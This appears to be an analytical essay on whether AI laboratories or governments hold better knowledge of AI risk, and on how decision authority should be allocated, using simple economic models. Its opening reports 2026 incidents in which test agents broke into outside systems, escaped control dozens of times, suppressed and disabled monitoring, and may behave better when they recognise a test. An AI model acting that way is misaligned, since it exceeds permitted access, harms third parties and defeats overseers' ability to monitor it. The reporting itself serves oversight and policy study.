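The incidents of 2026 are harder to reconcile with the idea that a laboratory knows its own systems. From 11 to 13 July, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed this on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published in August, OpenAI found on 20 July that the agents were probably its own. It announced this the next day, as Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) recounts. Hugging Face had made the attack public four days before OpenAI linked it to a test OpenAI was running.

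In June an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for health statistics, but OpenAI did not learn of it until August. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese confirmed the intrusion in late September and said the agent had opened non-public files.

Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had gained access to the systems of three organisations during its own tests. Some of the access dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A disclosure date shows only the latest a company could have learned of an incident, so Anthropic may have found out some weeks earlier.

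California's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena in October, and the state sued the company in November over the Hugging Face attack. According to the complaint, OpenAI had told the attorney general's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The state thus got a count of incidents from the company, but only months after some of them had occurred.

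The attorney general alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped before the attack, in the words of CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The distinction matters to the question of who knows more, because missing the signs would mean OpenAI lacked technical risk knowledge it could have had, while ignoring them would mean it had the knowledge and the problem was bias. OpenAI replies that every major laboratory has faced the same challenge, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

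The count of 80 also depends on how well OpenAI monitors its agents. If it detects half of all such incidents, 80 known cases imply about 160 in total. If it detects four fifths, they imply about 100. Outsiders don't know what share OpenAI detects, and the company can't be certain either. In early October it reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, as the state pointed out in its lawsuit.

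This does not mean that governments knew sooner. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, but the company that had the test records could much more easily identify whose agents were responsible. Laboratories have most of the evidence about what their systems do, but in these cases they had not examined it in time. More monitoring staff could fix part of that problem without anyone outside the company learning more. Both companies paused some work after the incidents, which suggests that what they learned changed their view of the risk.

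### Who knows more about each kind of risk

Governments that have nuclear weapons almost certainly know more about the nuclear danger than AI companies do. A company could hire physicists, but it could not lawfully give them the classified material they would need. Companies know more only about what their models can do and what their users ask.

The answer for biological weapons is much less certain. Much of biology is published, so a laboratory can hire biologists and test its models without access to state secrets. Governments may know more about past weapons programmes and about groups now seeking such weapons. AISI argued in 2024 that state testers can use this kind of national security information in their evaluations, but it is hard to tell from outside how much difference this makes.

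Public testers have also built up expertise in biology. AISI's first report on AI trends, which Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* summarised in December 2025, drew on two years of tests and found that some systems did better than researchers with doctorates on tests of scientific knowledge. AISI's testers also found a way round the safeguards of every system they examined, though the time they needed to find a general method rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. In October 2026 AISI published studies of specialised biological models, including one on whether removing dangerous material from training data is a lasting safeguard. AISI can also compare the safeguards of several companies, while each laboratory sees who tries to misuse its own model after release. Laboratories and governments probably have complementary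 knowledge of biological risk, but the public evidence is too thin to say which knows more.

In cybersecurity, laboratories seem to learn first what a new model can do. OpenAI had concluded by the time it released Astra on 3 September that the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). AISI had meanwhile spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. In December, AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had broken in on all 12 attempts and that GPT-6 Astra had succeeded in every run it completed (Engadget, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*). AISI may have known the result for some time before publishing it, but its forecast had underestimated a model that OpenAI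 already considered exceptionally capable.

The harm such a model could do also depends on the networks it might attack, which governments know more about. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organisations on their defences, helped to review Zero Energy's design. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that Zero Energy had no human defenders. But Haigh said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. OpenAI could measure Astra's skill without knowing how many British companies run outdated software. One can be fairly confident of this division of knowledge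 because both sides have published evidence for it.

Laboratories have the largest advantage in evidence when the risk is loss of control. They alone can follow a model through training, and they have the records of what it did when their staff used it. That advantage is clear, but the incidents give much less reason to trust the conclusions that laboratories draw from their records. Testing is also difficult for both governments and laboratories, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. AISI has begun to test the systems that companies use to monitor their own models, which could show how much those companies are likely to miss. It still needs their permission, and if monitoring fails inside a laboratory, a government may be unable to find out until somebody outside is harmed.

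## Who should decide when each party knows only one half?

Laboratories know a good deal about rivals and governments know some things about technical risk, so the common picture that each party knows just one half is only roughly right. Even if it were exactly right, it would not settle who should decide. If only a laboratory knew how dangerous the next step is, only a government knew how close the rivals are, and neither could tell the other, whoever decided would lack half of the relevant information.

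### Two halves that add up

In a simple invented model, the value of advancing rather than waiting is *X* + *Y*. Only the government knows *X*, which depends on rivals. *X* is positive if they are closer than people generally think, which makes waiting worse, and negative if they are further behind. Only the laboratory knows *Y*, which depends on technical risk. *Y* is positive if the step is safer than people generally think and negative if it is more dangerous.

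*X* and *Y* both average zero, so advancing and waiting look equally good before anyone learns anything. Both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and knowing one doesn't help predict the other. The standard deviation, or spread, is 1 for *X* and 3 for *Y*, so typical news about the risk changes the value of the step three times as much as typical news about rivals. These spreads are assumed for convenience, and in reality the government's half could have the larger one.

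Suppose the laboratory decides alone and wants what is best for everyone. As far as it knows, *X* averages zero, so it advances whenever *Y* is above zero. Its average payoff is the average of *Y* with every negative value counted as zero, because waiting is worth zero. For a normal distribution with spread *s*, that average is

*s* × ∫₀^∞ *z*φ(*z*) d*z* = *s* × φ(0) = *s*/√(2π) ≈ 0.399*s*

where φ(*z*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *z*. The laboratory therefore achieves 0.399 × 3, or about 1.20. A government deciding alone achieves about 0.40. Someone who knew both halves would face a combined spread of √(1² + 3²), or about 3.16, and would achieve 1.26.

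In this example the laboratory should decide, because it does almost as well with its half of the information as it would with all of it. It makes the wrong choice about 10% of the time, compared with about 40% for the government. Its mistakes are also less serious on average, because it goes wrong only when the information about rivals outweighs the information about risk, and in those cases taking the step is usually only slightly better or worse than not taking it.

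This is standard reasoning about the value of information. *The Value of Information and Stochastic Programming* defines the "expected value of perfect information" as the expected gain from knowing in advance how uncertain events will turn out, and treats it as the most that any investigation could be worth. A government with the right to decide would gain up to 0.86 from learning the laboratory's half, while a laboratory with that right would gain only about 0.06 from learning the government's half.

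### The half that matters more

The decision should go to whoever knows the half that could change the consequences more, even if the other party knows more facts. A laboratory could have thousands of pages of test results for a model that everyone already expects to be about as dangerous as the last one. If a government had one intercepted message showing that a rival would finish in a month rather than two years, it might have the more important half despite knowing less.

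Information that both parties have doesn't count towards either spread. When CAISI publishes an estimate that a Chinese model is eight months behind, the laboratories can read it too, so *X* includes only what the government knows beyond that estimate, such as secret information about an unreleased model. If the government's intelligence agencies know little that isn't public, the spread of *X* is small, however important the rivals are. Likewise, a laboratory's spread is small if it has already published most of what it knows about its model.

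The value of each party's information also depends on how good the step looks at the outset. If everyone agrees that advancing is worth 2 on average, instead of zero, the government's information is worth only about 0.008, because news about rivals would rarely be bad enough to change the decision. The laboratory's information is still worth about 0.45. The same figures apply if the agreed average is −2. The party whose information is likely to change the estimate less therefore has its strongest claim to a say when the decision is close.

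Economists have reached similar conclusions about companies. In *Allocation of Decision-making Authority*, Harris and Raviv (2005) studied a chief executive and a division manager who each have private information about how much to invest. They found that the chief executive is more likely to delegate when the manager's information is more important, and less likely when her own is. In *Authority in a Theory of the Firm*, Deimen and Szalay model an owner who can set production herself or leave it to others. Her choice depends partly on how uncertain demand is relative to costs. Both models concern profits rather than catastrophes, but their reasoning about information doesn't depend on what is at stake.

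### How much bias is too much?

So far the laboratory has wanted what is best for everyone. Now suppose it also wants revenue or prestige, and acts as if advancing were worth *b* more than it really is. It advances whenever *Y* is above −*b*, so it now takes some steps that its own information should have ruled out. Its average payoff, measured by what is good for everyone, is

3 × ∫ *z*φ(*z*) d*z*, taken from −*b*/3 upwards, = 3φ(*b*/3)

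A bias of 1 reduces this payoff from 1.20 to 1.13. A small bias changes the decision only when the options have nearly equal payoffs, so a wrong choice loses little. A bias of 3 reduces the payoff to 0.73.

The government becomes the better decider once 3φ(*b*/3) is less than φ(0), its own payoff. That happens when e^(−*b*²/18) is less than one third, or

*b* > 3√(2 ln 3) ≈ 4.45

A laboratory with a bias of 4.45 would go ahead 93% of the time, although only half of all steps are worth taking. It would still do as well as an unbiased government that knew nothing about the risk. This high tolerance for bias depends on the laboratory's half having three times the spread of *X*. If the spread of *X* were 2 instead of 1, the bias at which the two do equally well would fall to about 2.70. With equal spreads, an unbiased government would do better than a laboratory with any bias.

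Outsiders can't infer a bias from how often a laboratory goes ahead with the steps it considers. A laboratory that almost always goes ahead may be reckless, or it may have had mostly good steps to consider. To tell which, outsiders would need to compare its decisions with what it knew at the time.

Governments can be biased too, perhaps towards beating a foreign rival or towards avoiding blame for an accident. The same bias does more damage when the party deciding knows the narrower half. A bias of 1 in either direction lowers the laboratory's payoff by about 5% but the government's by about 39%, because the government has so little information that a bias more easily leads it to the wrong decision. If the government had a bias of 1, the laboratory would still decide better until its own bias reached about 5.4.

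Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, likewise found that a boss should hand control to a better-informed subordinate if their conflict of interest is small enough relative to the boss's uncertainty. He compared delegating the decision with asking the subordinate for advice, but the *X* + *Y* model doesn't allow advice. Harris and Raviv let both sides communicate, and found that a larger conflict of interest can make the chief executive more willing to delegate. This is probably because a more biased manager also gives less useful advice, which makes keeping the decision less attractive too.

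### When both hold power

A government and a laboratory might share the right to decide. Either might be able to take the step alone, for example if the government could order it or carry it out itself. Or both might have to agree, for example if the laboratory needed a licence. Assume again that neither is biased and that each considers only its own half of the information.

There are four equally likely combinations of good and bad news:

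| Laboratory's news about risk | Government's news about rivals | Average value of advancing |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Favours advancing | 3.19 |
| Good | Favours waiting | 1.60 |
| Bad | Favours advancing | −1.60 |
| Bad | Favours waiting | −3.19 |

If either party may act alone, they take the step unless neither favours it, so they take it 75% of the time. They gain 1.60 when only the laboratory favours the step and lose 1.60 when only the government does, so those two cases cancel out. They gain 3.19 when both favour it, which happens a quarter of the time, so their average payoff is 0.80. If both must agree, they take the step only in that case, and their average payoff is again 0.80.

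A laboratory deciding alone would achieve 1.20 because it takes the step in the first two cases and avoids it in the others. When the two parties disagree, the laboratory is usually right because its half is larger, but neither form of shared power uses this fact. Under both rules, the payoff is the average of what each party would achieve alone. Although sharing power in either way brings in a second party's knowledge, it can therefore never be better than giving the decision to whichever party would do better alone.

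When either party may act, they take bad steps even though each is completely right about its own half. This differs from the unilateralist's curse as modeled by Bostrom and colleagues, where the parties go wrong because their estimates contain errors, so better estimates would reduce the problem. Here, more accurate tests or better spies would not help, because each party already knows its own half fully.

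A second party also does more harm when the halves differ in size. Bostrom and colleagues gave an example in which the true value of the step and each party's error both have a spread of 1. One party acting on its own estimate would achieve a payoff of about 0.28, and so would two parties if either could act. The payoff is the same because their estimates are equally good, so the step is worth nothing on average when they disagree. In the *X* + *Y* model, by contrast, adding a second party reduces the payoff by a third.

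Choosing the right party also matters much more when each knows only one half. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of their paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) considered a rule that only the tallest member of the group may act. The rule removes the curse and does nearly as well as a much more complicated calculation, because every member's estimate is equally good. In the *X* + *Y* model, choosing a decider by height would also stop the parties from acting too often, but if the rule picked the government, the payoff would be 0.40 instead of 1.20.

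### Do rational parties avoid the problem?

Bostrom and colleagues partly anticipated a well-known reply to the unilateralist's curse. The reply is that a rational party should notice that its choice matters only if nobody else acts, and that the others' inaction is information.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a forum post, makes this argument with a group of scientists who each decide whether to publish a dangerous discovery. They are equally good judges, and each forms an independent impression of whether publication would do more good than harm. Suppose everyone with a favorable impression publishes. A scientist with a favorable impression can then reason that her choice matters only if all the others had unfavorable ones, in which case she is probably wrong and should stay silent. But if everybody reasons this way, the others would stay silent whatever they thought, so she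 can infer nothing from their silence and should trust her own impression.

The solution is for each scientist with a good impression of a discovery to publish only some of the time. As the group grows, the chance that somebody publishes a harmful discovery then levels off instead of rising towards certainty. The level depends on how accurate the scientists are and how much they fear each kind of mistake. According to the post, they would still do far better by taking a majority vote.

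The same reasoning applies to the *X* + *Y* model. If either party may act, the government's choice matters only when the laboratory does nothing, which means the news about risk is bad. *Y* then averages about −2.4, so the government should act alone only if *X* is above roughly 2.4. The laboratory knows that the government will almost never act, so it learns almost nothing from the government's inaction and can keep relying on its own half. Each party's best threshold depends on the other's, and the two are consistent when the government acts if *X* is above 2.38 and the laboratory acts if *Y* is above 0.02.

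With these thresholds the payoff is 1.198, compared with 1.197 for the laboratory alone. The reply is therefore right that rational parties can avoid the damage from shared power, since the payoff rises from 0.80 to 1.20. They avoid it because the government almost completely withdraws from the decision, acting on its own information less than 1% of the time. Its knowledge barely affects the outcome, so the payoff stays below the 1.26 possible with both halves of the information.

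In the model by Bostrom and colleagues, both parties become more cautious to the same degree. In their two-party example, each should act only if it estimates the value of the step at 0.54 or more. In the *X* + *Y* model, by contrast, the party with the narrower half exercises nearly all of the restraint.

Rational parties gain more from sharing power when their halves of the information matter equally. If both spreads were 1, either party alone would achieve 0.40, and a party with full information would achieve 0.56. Two parties who each allowed for the other's inaction would achieve 0.49, about half of the possible improvement over deciding alone. The case for a single decider is therefore strongest when one half clearly matters more than the other.

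A government could also leave the decision to the laboratory except when its own information was extreme. *Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Norman Sørensen, 2014) analysed this arrangement for a manager who can approve a project, reject it, or let an expert decide. In the *X* + *Y* model, the government would step in when *X* was above 2.39 or below −2.39, which happens less than 2% of the time, and the payoff would rise only to 1.200. These improvements are small because the government's half was narrow.

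Real organisations might not reason this carefully. The argument about being decisive goes back to *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998), which applied it to juries. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) tested it on groups of three and six people. Under a unanimity rule, many of them voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their own information pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicts. The theory predicted the groups' decisions less well. A government and a laboratory would have a harder task than these volunteers, because they would also need to know how much the other party's half varies, and nobody would tell them the odds.

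### A veto over a biased laboratory

People who distrust laboratories often want the government to have a veto, so that the laboratory would still propose each step but the government could block it. The table below shows the average payoff at several levels of laboratory bias, first if the laboratory decides alone and then if an unbiased government must also agree. A government deciding alone would average 0.40 at every level of bias.

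| Laboratory's bias | Share of steps it would take alone | Laboratory alone | Both must agree, each looking only at its own half | Both must agree, each allowing for the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.20 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 63% | 1.13 | 0.82 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 75% | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 84% | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 4.45 | 93% | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| 6 | 98% | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.44 |

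A government that considers only its own intelligence about rivals will block every step when that intelligence favours waiting, even steps the laboratory correctly thinks are very safe. Such a veto does more harm than good until the laboratory's bias reaches about 3.2. The veto is still better than letting the government decide alone, because the laboratory rules out the most dangerous steps.

A more careful government would treat the laboratory's proposal as weak evidence that the risk was low. If the laboratory's bias were 2, for instance, the government would block a step only if *X* was below about −1.2. But the laboratory would expect steps to be blocked when the government's intelligence about rivals weighed most heavily against them, so it would accept a little more danger than if it were deciding alone.

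Garfagnini and colleagues found the same weakness in a different model, where a manager and a biased expert each have their own evidence about a single question. When both must vote to accept a project, the expert can be less cautious because the manager might still reject it. Feddersen and Pesendorfer likewise showed that requiring a unanimous verdict can give a jury a high chance of both convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty.

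In the *X* + *Y* model this effect is small. A careful veto lowers the payoff by less than 0.01 when the laboratory's bias is below about 2.3, and raises it when the bias is larger. At a bias of 4.45, the laboratory and the government would each achieve 0.40 alone, and a careful veto raises the payoff to 0.54. The cruder veto appears to do even better at that bias, but only because the table assumes that the laboratory does not respond to it by accepting more danger. Dessein, by contrast, found that keeping a veto typically makes the person in charge worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme.

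If outsiders can't tell how biased a laboratory is, these figures support a careful veto, since it does little harm if the laboratory is trustworthy and helps considerably if it isn't. They don't support a veto by officials who ignore what the laboratory knows.

### When the two halves interact

The value of news about a rival depends on how risky the step is, so adding *X* and *Y* is only a convenient simplification. Even a small chance of losing the race may justify a nearly harmless step, but a close rival is a much weaker reason to take one that would probably end in disaster.

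Suppose the leading developer is deciding whether to take a step that would cause a disaster with probability *p*, whoever takes it. A disaster is a loss of *L* = 100. If a rival takes the step first and succeeds, the leader's side loses 10. If the leader waits, the rival goes ahead with probability *q*. The laboratory knows *p* and the government knows *q*.

Advancing has an expected cost of *pL*. Waiting costs nothing if the rival also waits. If the rival goes ahead, the expected cost is *pL* + 10(1 − *p*), because the step either causes the same disaster or gives the rival its success. Advancing is therefore better only if *pL* is less than *q* × [*pL* + 10(1 − *p*)], which means

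*q* > *pL* / [*pL* + 10(1 − *p*)]

| Risk of disaster, *p* | Chance that the rival goes ahead, *q*, above which advancing is better |
|---|---|
| 2% | 17% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 30% | 81% |
| 60% | 94% |

A government that knows only that *q* is 50% can't tell whether to advance. It should if the risk is 2% but not if it is 30%. A laboratory that knows the risk is 30% also needs to know whether the rival is 70% or 90% likely to go ahead. In the *X* + *Y* model, each party's information counted for or against advancing by a fixed amount. Here, the risk known to the laboratory determines how certain the government must be that the rival will go ahead before it should advance.

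The condition is simpler in terms of odds. Advancing is better if the odds that the rival goes ahead are greater than *L*/10 times the odds of disaster. In this example, *L*/10 is 10. At a 30% risk, the odds of disaster are 3 to 7, so the odds that the rival goes ahead must be better than 30 to 7, a probability of about 81%.

The sizes of the two losses affect the decision only through their ratio, which neither tests nor spies can supply. If losing to the rival were as bad as the disaster, advancing would be better whenever the rival's chance of going ahead (*q*) was greater than the risk of disaster (*p*). If losing were only a hundredth as bad, advancing at a 2% risk of disaster would be better only if the rival were more than 67% likely to go ahead.

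Bias can enter through this ratio even when everyone agrees about the risk. A company might collapse if it lost the race, while the public would lose far less. If the company counted a rival's success as a loss of 10, it would accept a 30% risk of disaster once the rival was 81% likely to go ahead. If it counted that loss as 50, the threshold would fall to 46%. A government worried about an authoritarian rival might put a similarly high figure on losing, and it could be right to do so if the public's loss was that large.

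The earlier rule for choosing a decider still applies, but it now depends on whose information would change the decision. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 2% or 30%, and only the laboratory knows which. If the government can discover only whether the rival is 40% or 60% likely to go ahead, the best choice is to advance at a 2% risk and wait at 30%, whichever rival figure is correct. The government's information would therefore not change the decision of someone who knows the risk. If the government can instead discover whether the rival is 10% or 90% likely to go ahead, the best choice depends only on which of those two figures is correct.

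| What the government can discover about *q* | Average loss if the laboratory decides | Average loss if the government decides | Average loss with both halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether it is 40% or 60% | 10.25 | 12.20 | 10.25 |
| Whether it is 10% or 90% | 10.25 | 9.22 | 9.22 |

The laboratory's information and the average chance that the rival goes ahead are the same in both rows. The only difference is how well the government can tell whether the rival is about to go ahead. A benchmark comparison may not be enough to tell this, because it doesn't show what the rival intends to do next.

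### What changes without the assumptions

The thresholds for *q* assume that both developers' systems are equally dangerous. If the rival's system would cause a disaster with probability *p*′, advancing is better when *q* is above *pL* / [*p*′*L* + 10(1 − *p*′)]. If the leader's risk is 30% and the rival's is 60%, the threshold falls from 81% to 47%. If the rival's risk is only 20%, the leader should wait even if the rival is certain to go ahead, because the rival's system is less likely to cause a disaster.

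Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calls the extra reason to go first a "saviour premium". In his model, it equals the harm a disaster would cause multiplied by how much safer a developer believes itself to be than its rival. The developers who fear a disaster most may therefore be the most eager to go first, if they also believe they are more careful than their rivals.

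This reasoning is sound if the belief is true, but two rival developers can't each be safer than the other. Suppose two laboratories each believe that their own risk is 30% and the other's is 60%, when both are at 45%. Each would advance if it thought the other was more than 47% likely to do so, although the correct threshold is 89%. To avoid this mistake, they would need to compare the safety of both systems, which takes technical skill and access to the rival. Perhaps neither a laboratory nor the government has both the skill and the access.

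When the risk is equal and the rival is certain to go ahead, advancing is better at any risk below 100%, however bad the disaster would be. Tan derives the same result by comparing the developer that goes first with the one that follows. Both suffer the disaster if it happens, so its harm cancels out. This result depends on the rival's choice being fixed. Even if the rival is 90% certain to go ahead, the leader should wait if the risk is above about 47%.

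The thresholds also assume that going first ends the race. Suppose a rival is certain to take the same gamble even after the leader has succeeded, with a separate chance of disaster. Going first then keeps the leader's advantage but exposes the world to two chances of disaster, so the leader should do it only if the risk is below 10%. At 10%, the expected loss from the second gamble equals the 10 the leader would lose by letting the rival win. Anyone who argues for accepting a 30% risk because a rival is close therefore has to explain how going first would stop the rival.

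The thresholds may overstate the value of waiting, because they rest on the assumption that if the rival also waits, nobody ever takes the step. More realistically, the leader would take it later. If safety work in the meantime would cut the risk from 30% to 20%, the threshold falls from 81% to 59%. If the leader would learn nothing by waiting, it should go ahead now whenever there is any chance of losing to the rival.

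Both models treat the rival's behaviour as an unknown fact that doesn't depend on what the decision-maker knows. Knowing more then can't leave a lone decision-maker worse off on average, since she can ignore what she learns. But it can if someone else reacts to what she knows. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) gives an example in which a defender facing an attacker has help from an AI system that learns the defender's circumstances and can reveal them publicly. The defender ends up worse off on average than without the system. Promising in advance to reveal nothing would help, but the attacker would have no reason to believe the promise, because once the system knows the facts it sometimes has an incentive to disclose them. A government known to have excellent intelligence on a rival could face a similar problem if the rival hurried because it expected the government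 to act on that intelligence.

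## Can the two halves be put together?

In the *X* + *Y* model, someone who knew both halves would achieve 1.26, more than either party achieves alone or by sharing power without communicating. The obvious way to reach 1.26 is for the government and the laboratory to tell each other what they know. This can fail even when everyone is honest, and it is less reliable when the speaker wants a particular answer.

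### When everyone is honest

Psychologists use hidden-profile tasks to study honest talk. In these tasks, the best option looks poor to each member of a group because each member knows the option's faults but only a few of its merits. The group can find the best option only if members pool what they know.

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked 228 students to choose between three invented candidates for student president, mostly by discussing them in groups of four. They wrote 16 items about each candidate. Candidate A had eight good points, four bad and four neutral, while B and C each had four good, four bad and eight neutral, so A was the best choice for anyone who had read everything.

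In some groups, every member read everything. In others, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of his good ones, and no two members read the same two. In one version, each member also read all of B's good points but only one of his bad ones. Together, the four members still had every item, and they were warned in the instructions that the others might know things they didn't.

83% of groups chose A when every member had read all the information, but only 18% did when members had to pool it. In the version that favoured B, discussion raised the share of students who mistakenly preferred him from 61% to 75%. Seven groups did choose A from scattered information, but each included at least two members who had preferred him from the start.

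Part of the explanation is that a fact is more likely to come up when more members know it. If each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact she knows, a fact that all four know comes up with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, while a fact that only one knows comes up 30% of the time. People also tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer. Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to help, so in one version they led half of each group towards B and the other half towards C, but those groups did no better.

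Later experiments mostly found the same thing. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies and found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members had full information. They also mentioned more shared than unshared facts, by about two standard deviations, which is a very large difference. In *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), groups of three tried to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. They spent more of the discussion on what everyone knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected how well they chose.

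The students who failed had no reason to deceive each other and nothing to keep secret, so a government and a laboratory can't assume that goodwill is enough. The failure rates probably don't carry over to governments and laboratories, though, because psychologists design these tasks so that the shared facts point to the wrong answer, and public information about AI may often point to the right one. Officials and engineers also know in advance that they have different expertise, whereas the students had only a general warning.

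The arithmetic of who mentions what still applies to a committee of six officials and one engineer. If each member again has a 30% chance of mentioning a fact they know, a fact that all six officials know comes up 88% of the time, and a fact that only the engineer knows comes up 30% of the time. Everyone on the committee will have read the same published system cards and benchmark estimates, and could easily spend the meeting on them. A chairman could reduce the problem by asking each side to share what only it knows before anyone states a preference.

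It may also help if the members already know each other. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave groups a murder mystery to solve. Strangers were the most likely to identify the right suspect when everybody had all the clues, but groups that included people who knew each other did better when the critical clues were not given to everyone. This is some reason to prefer a standing body to an emergency meeting, though solving a murder mystery is very different from making decisions about a training run.

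### When the speaker wants a particular answer

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a well-informed speaker who advises a listener with slightly different aims. The speaker can say anything without penalty, and the listener can't check it. Economists call this kind of communication cheap talk.

Suppose a government decides how much of a planned increase in computing power a laboratory may use, from none (0) to all (1). The best amount for everyone, θ, depends on how dangerous the increase is. Only the laboratory knows θ, and as far as the government knows, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The government wants θ, while the laboratory wants θ + 0.1, and the government knows about this bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the amount it wants and the amount the government allows.

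If the government believed whatever number it heard, a laboratory that knew 0.4 was best would say 0.5. If the government subtracted 0.1 from every report, the laboratory would say 0.6. The government therefore cannot trust an exact number, though it can sometimes trust a vague statement.

Suppose the laboratory says only "low" or "high", and *c* is the value of θ that divides them. The government allows the middle of the range it has heard, which is *c*/2 after "low" and (1 + *c*)/2 after "high". The words are credible only if a laboratory exactly at the dividing line has no preference between them, so the amount it wants must lie halfway between those two:

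*c* + 0.1 = (1 + 2*c*)/4, which gives *c* = 0.3

The government therefore allows 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". If the line were at 0.5, the government would allow 0.25 after "low" and 0.75 after "high". A laboratory that knew 0.45 was best would want 0.55, which is closer to 0.75 than to 0.25, so it would say "high" when it should say "low".

Three messages are impossible at this bias. In the lecture notes *Cheap Talk*, Wolitzky (2024) derives the general rule that each range must be wider than the one below it by four times the bias, which is 0.4 here. Two ranges, with widths of 0.3 and 0.7, fit between 0 and 1, but three would need a total width of more than 1.2.

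When θ lies in a range of width *w* and the government picks the middle, its average loss is *w*²/12. With two messages its loss is therefore

0.3 × 0.3²/12 + 0.7 × 0.7²/12 ≈ 0.031

compared with 1/12, or about 0.083, with no message at all. Talking removes well over half of the loss. The two words are not equally informative, however. "Low" goes against the laboratory's interest, and it narrows θ down to a range less than half as wide as "high" does. An official who hears a company admit to a danger has learned more than one who hears reassurance.

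The government could instead hand over the decision. The laboratory would then always choose 0.1 too much, which gives a loss of 0.1², or 0.010. That is about a third of the loss with talking, which illustrates Dessein's case for delegation. If the government hands over the decision but forbids anything above 0.9, the loss falls slightly, to about 0.009.

Cheap talk is useless if the speaker's and listener's interests differ too much. In this example, nothing the laboratory says is credible once its bias reaches 0.25. Wolitzky gives a more extreme case, in which the listener chooses between yes and no and the speaker always wants yes. The speaker would then say anything that would persuade the listener, whatever it knows. An application to release a finished model may come close to this case, unless the company itself would sometimes prefer to hold the model back.

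In a laboratory experiment reported in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026), people were more honest than the theory predicts. A manager had to choose one of three projects, and only a worker knew which was best. In three of the four possible situations, both wanted the same project. In the fourth, the worker's favourite paid him 120 and the manager 10, the manager's favourite reversed those payments, and a compromise paid each 80. The manager could listen to the worker and then choose, or let the worker choose from the projects she permitted.

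Workers almost always told managers the truth when their interests agreed and distorted it when their interests conflicted. Managers often kept the decision themselves and relied on what workers told them. When they did delegate, they restricted the worker's options more tightly if conflict was more likely. A government could similarly let a laboratory choose between waiting and internal use while ruling out public release.

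The pattern is less reassuring for decisions to advance AI than it first appears. A company that behaved like these workers would report accurately on most steps but mislead the government about the few where its profits conflict with public safety, which is where the government most needs accurate reports.

### When the listener knows something too

In the example so far, only the laboratory had private information, so the government could hand over the decision without losing the use of anything it knew. Now suppose the best amount is θ + ω, where ω depends on rivals and only the government knows it. The average of ω is zero, and knowing ω doesn't help to predict θ.

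If the government keeps the decision, it hears "low" or "high" from the laboratory and adds ω itself. The laboratory can't predict ω, so it has the same reasons to exaggerate as before and the loss is still 0.031. If the government hands over the decision without revealing ω, the loss is 0.010 plus the variance of ω. Handing over the decision is better only if that variance is below 1/48, a quarter of the variance of θ. This means the standard deviation of ω, which the government knows, must be less than half that of θ, which the laboratory knows.

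| Laboratory's bias | Credible messages | Loss if the government listens and decides | Loss from handing over, before counting ω | Handing over pays if ω's spread, relative to θ's, is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 | 20% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 | 40% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 1 (no information) | 0.083 | 0.090 | never |

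In this model, the government never gains by letting the laboratory decide if the spread of the government's knowledge is more than half that of the laboratory's, whatever the size of the bias. In the *X* + *Y* model, a well-meaning laboratory should decide whenever its half is larger. The condition is stricter here because the two sides can talk, which they could not do at all in the *X* + *Y* model.

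Oddly, the table also shows that more bias can be a reason to hand the decision to the laboratory. Suppose the spread of ω is a third of the spread of θ, as in the *X* + *Y* model. The government should then keep the decision if the laboratory's bias is 0.01 but hand it over if the bias is 0.05. This is because a nearly unbiased laboratory describes the risk precisely enough for the government to combine both halves itself, while a more biased one gives such vague advice that the government does better to give up its own half.

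Harris and Raviv give the same reason for why their chief executive sometimes delegates more to a more biased manager, which they point out can't happen in Dessein's model. For a government, this means that finding a company less trustworthy is not always a reason to take the decision away from it, though it is when the bias is large enough, as the last row shows.

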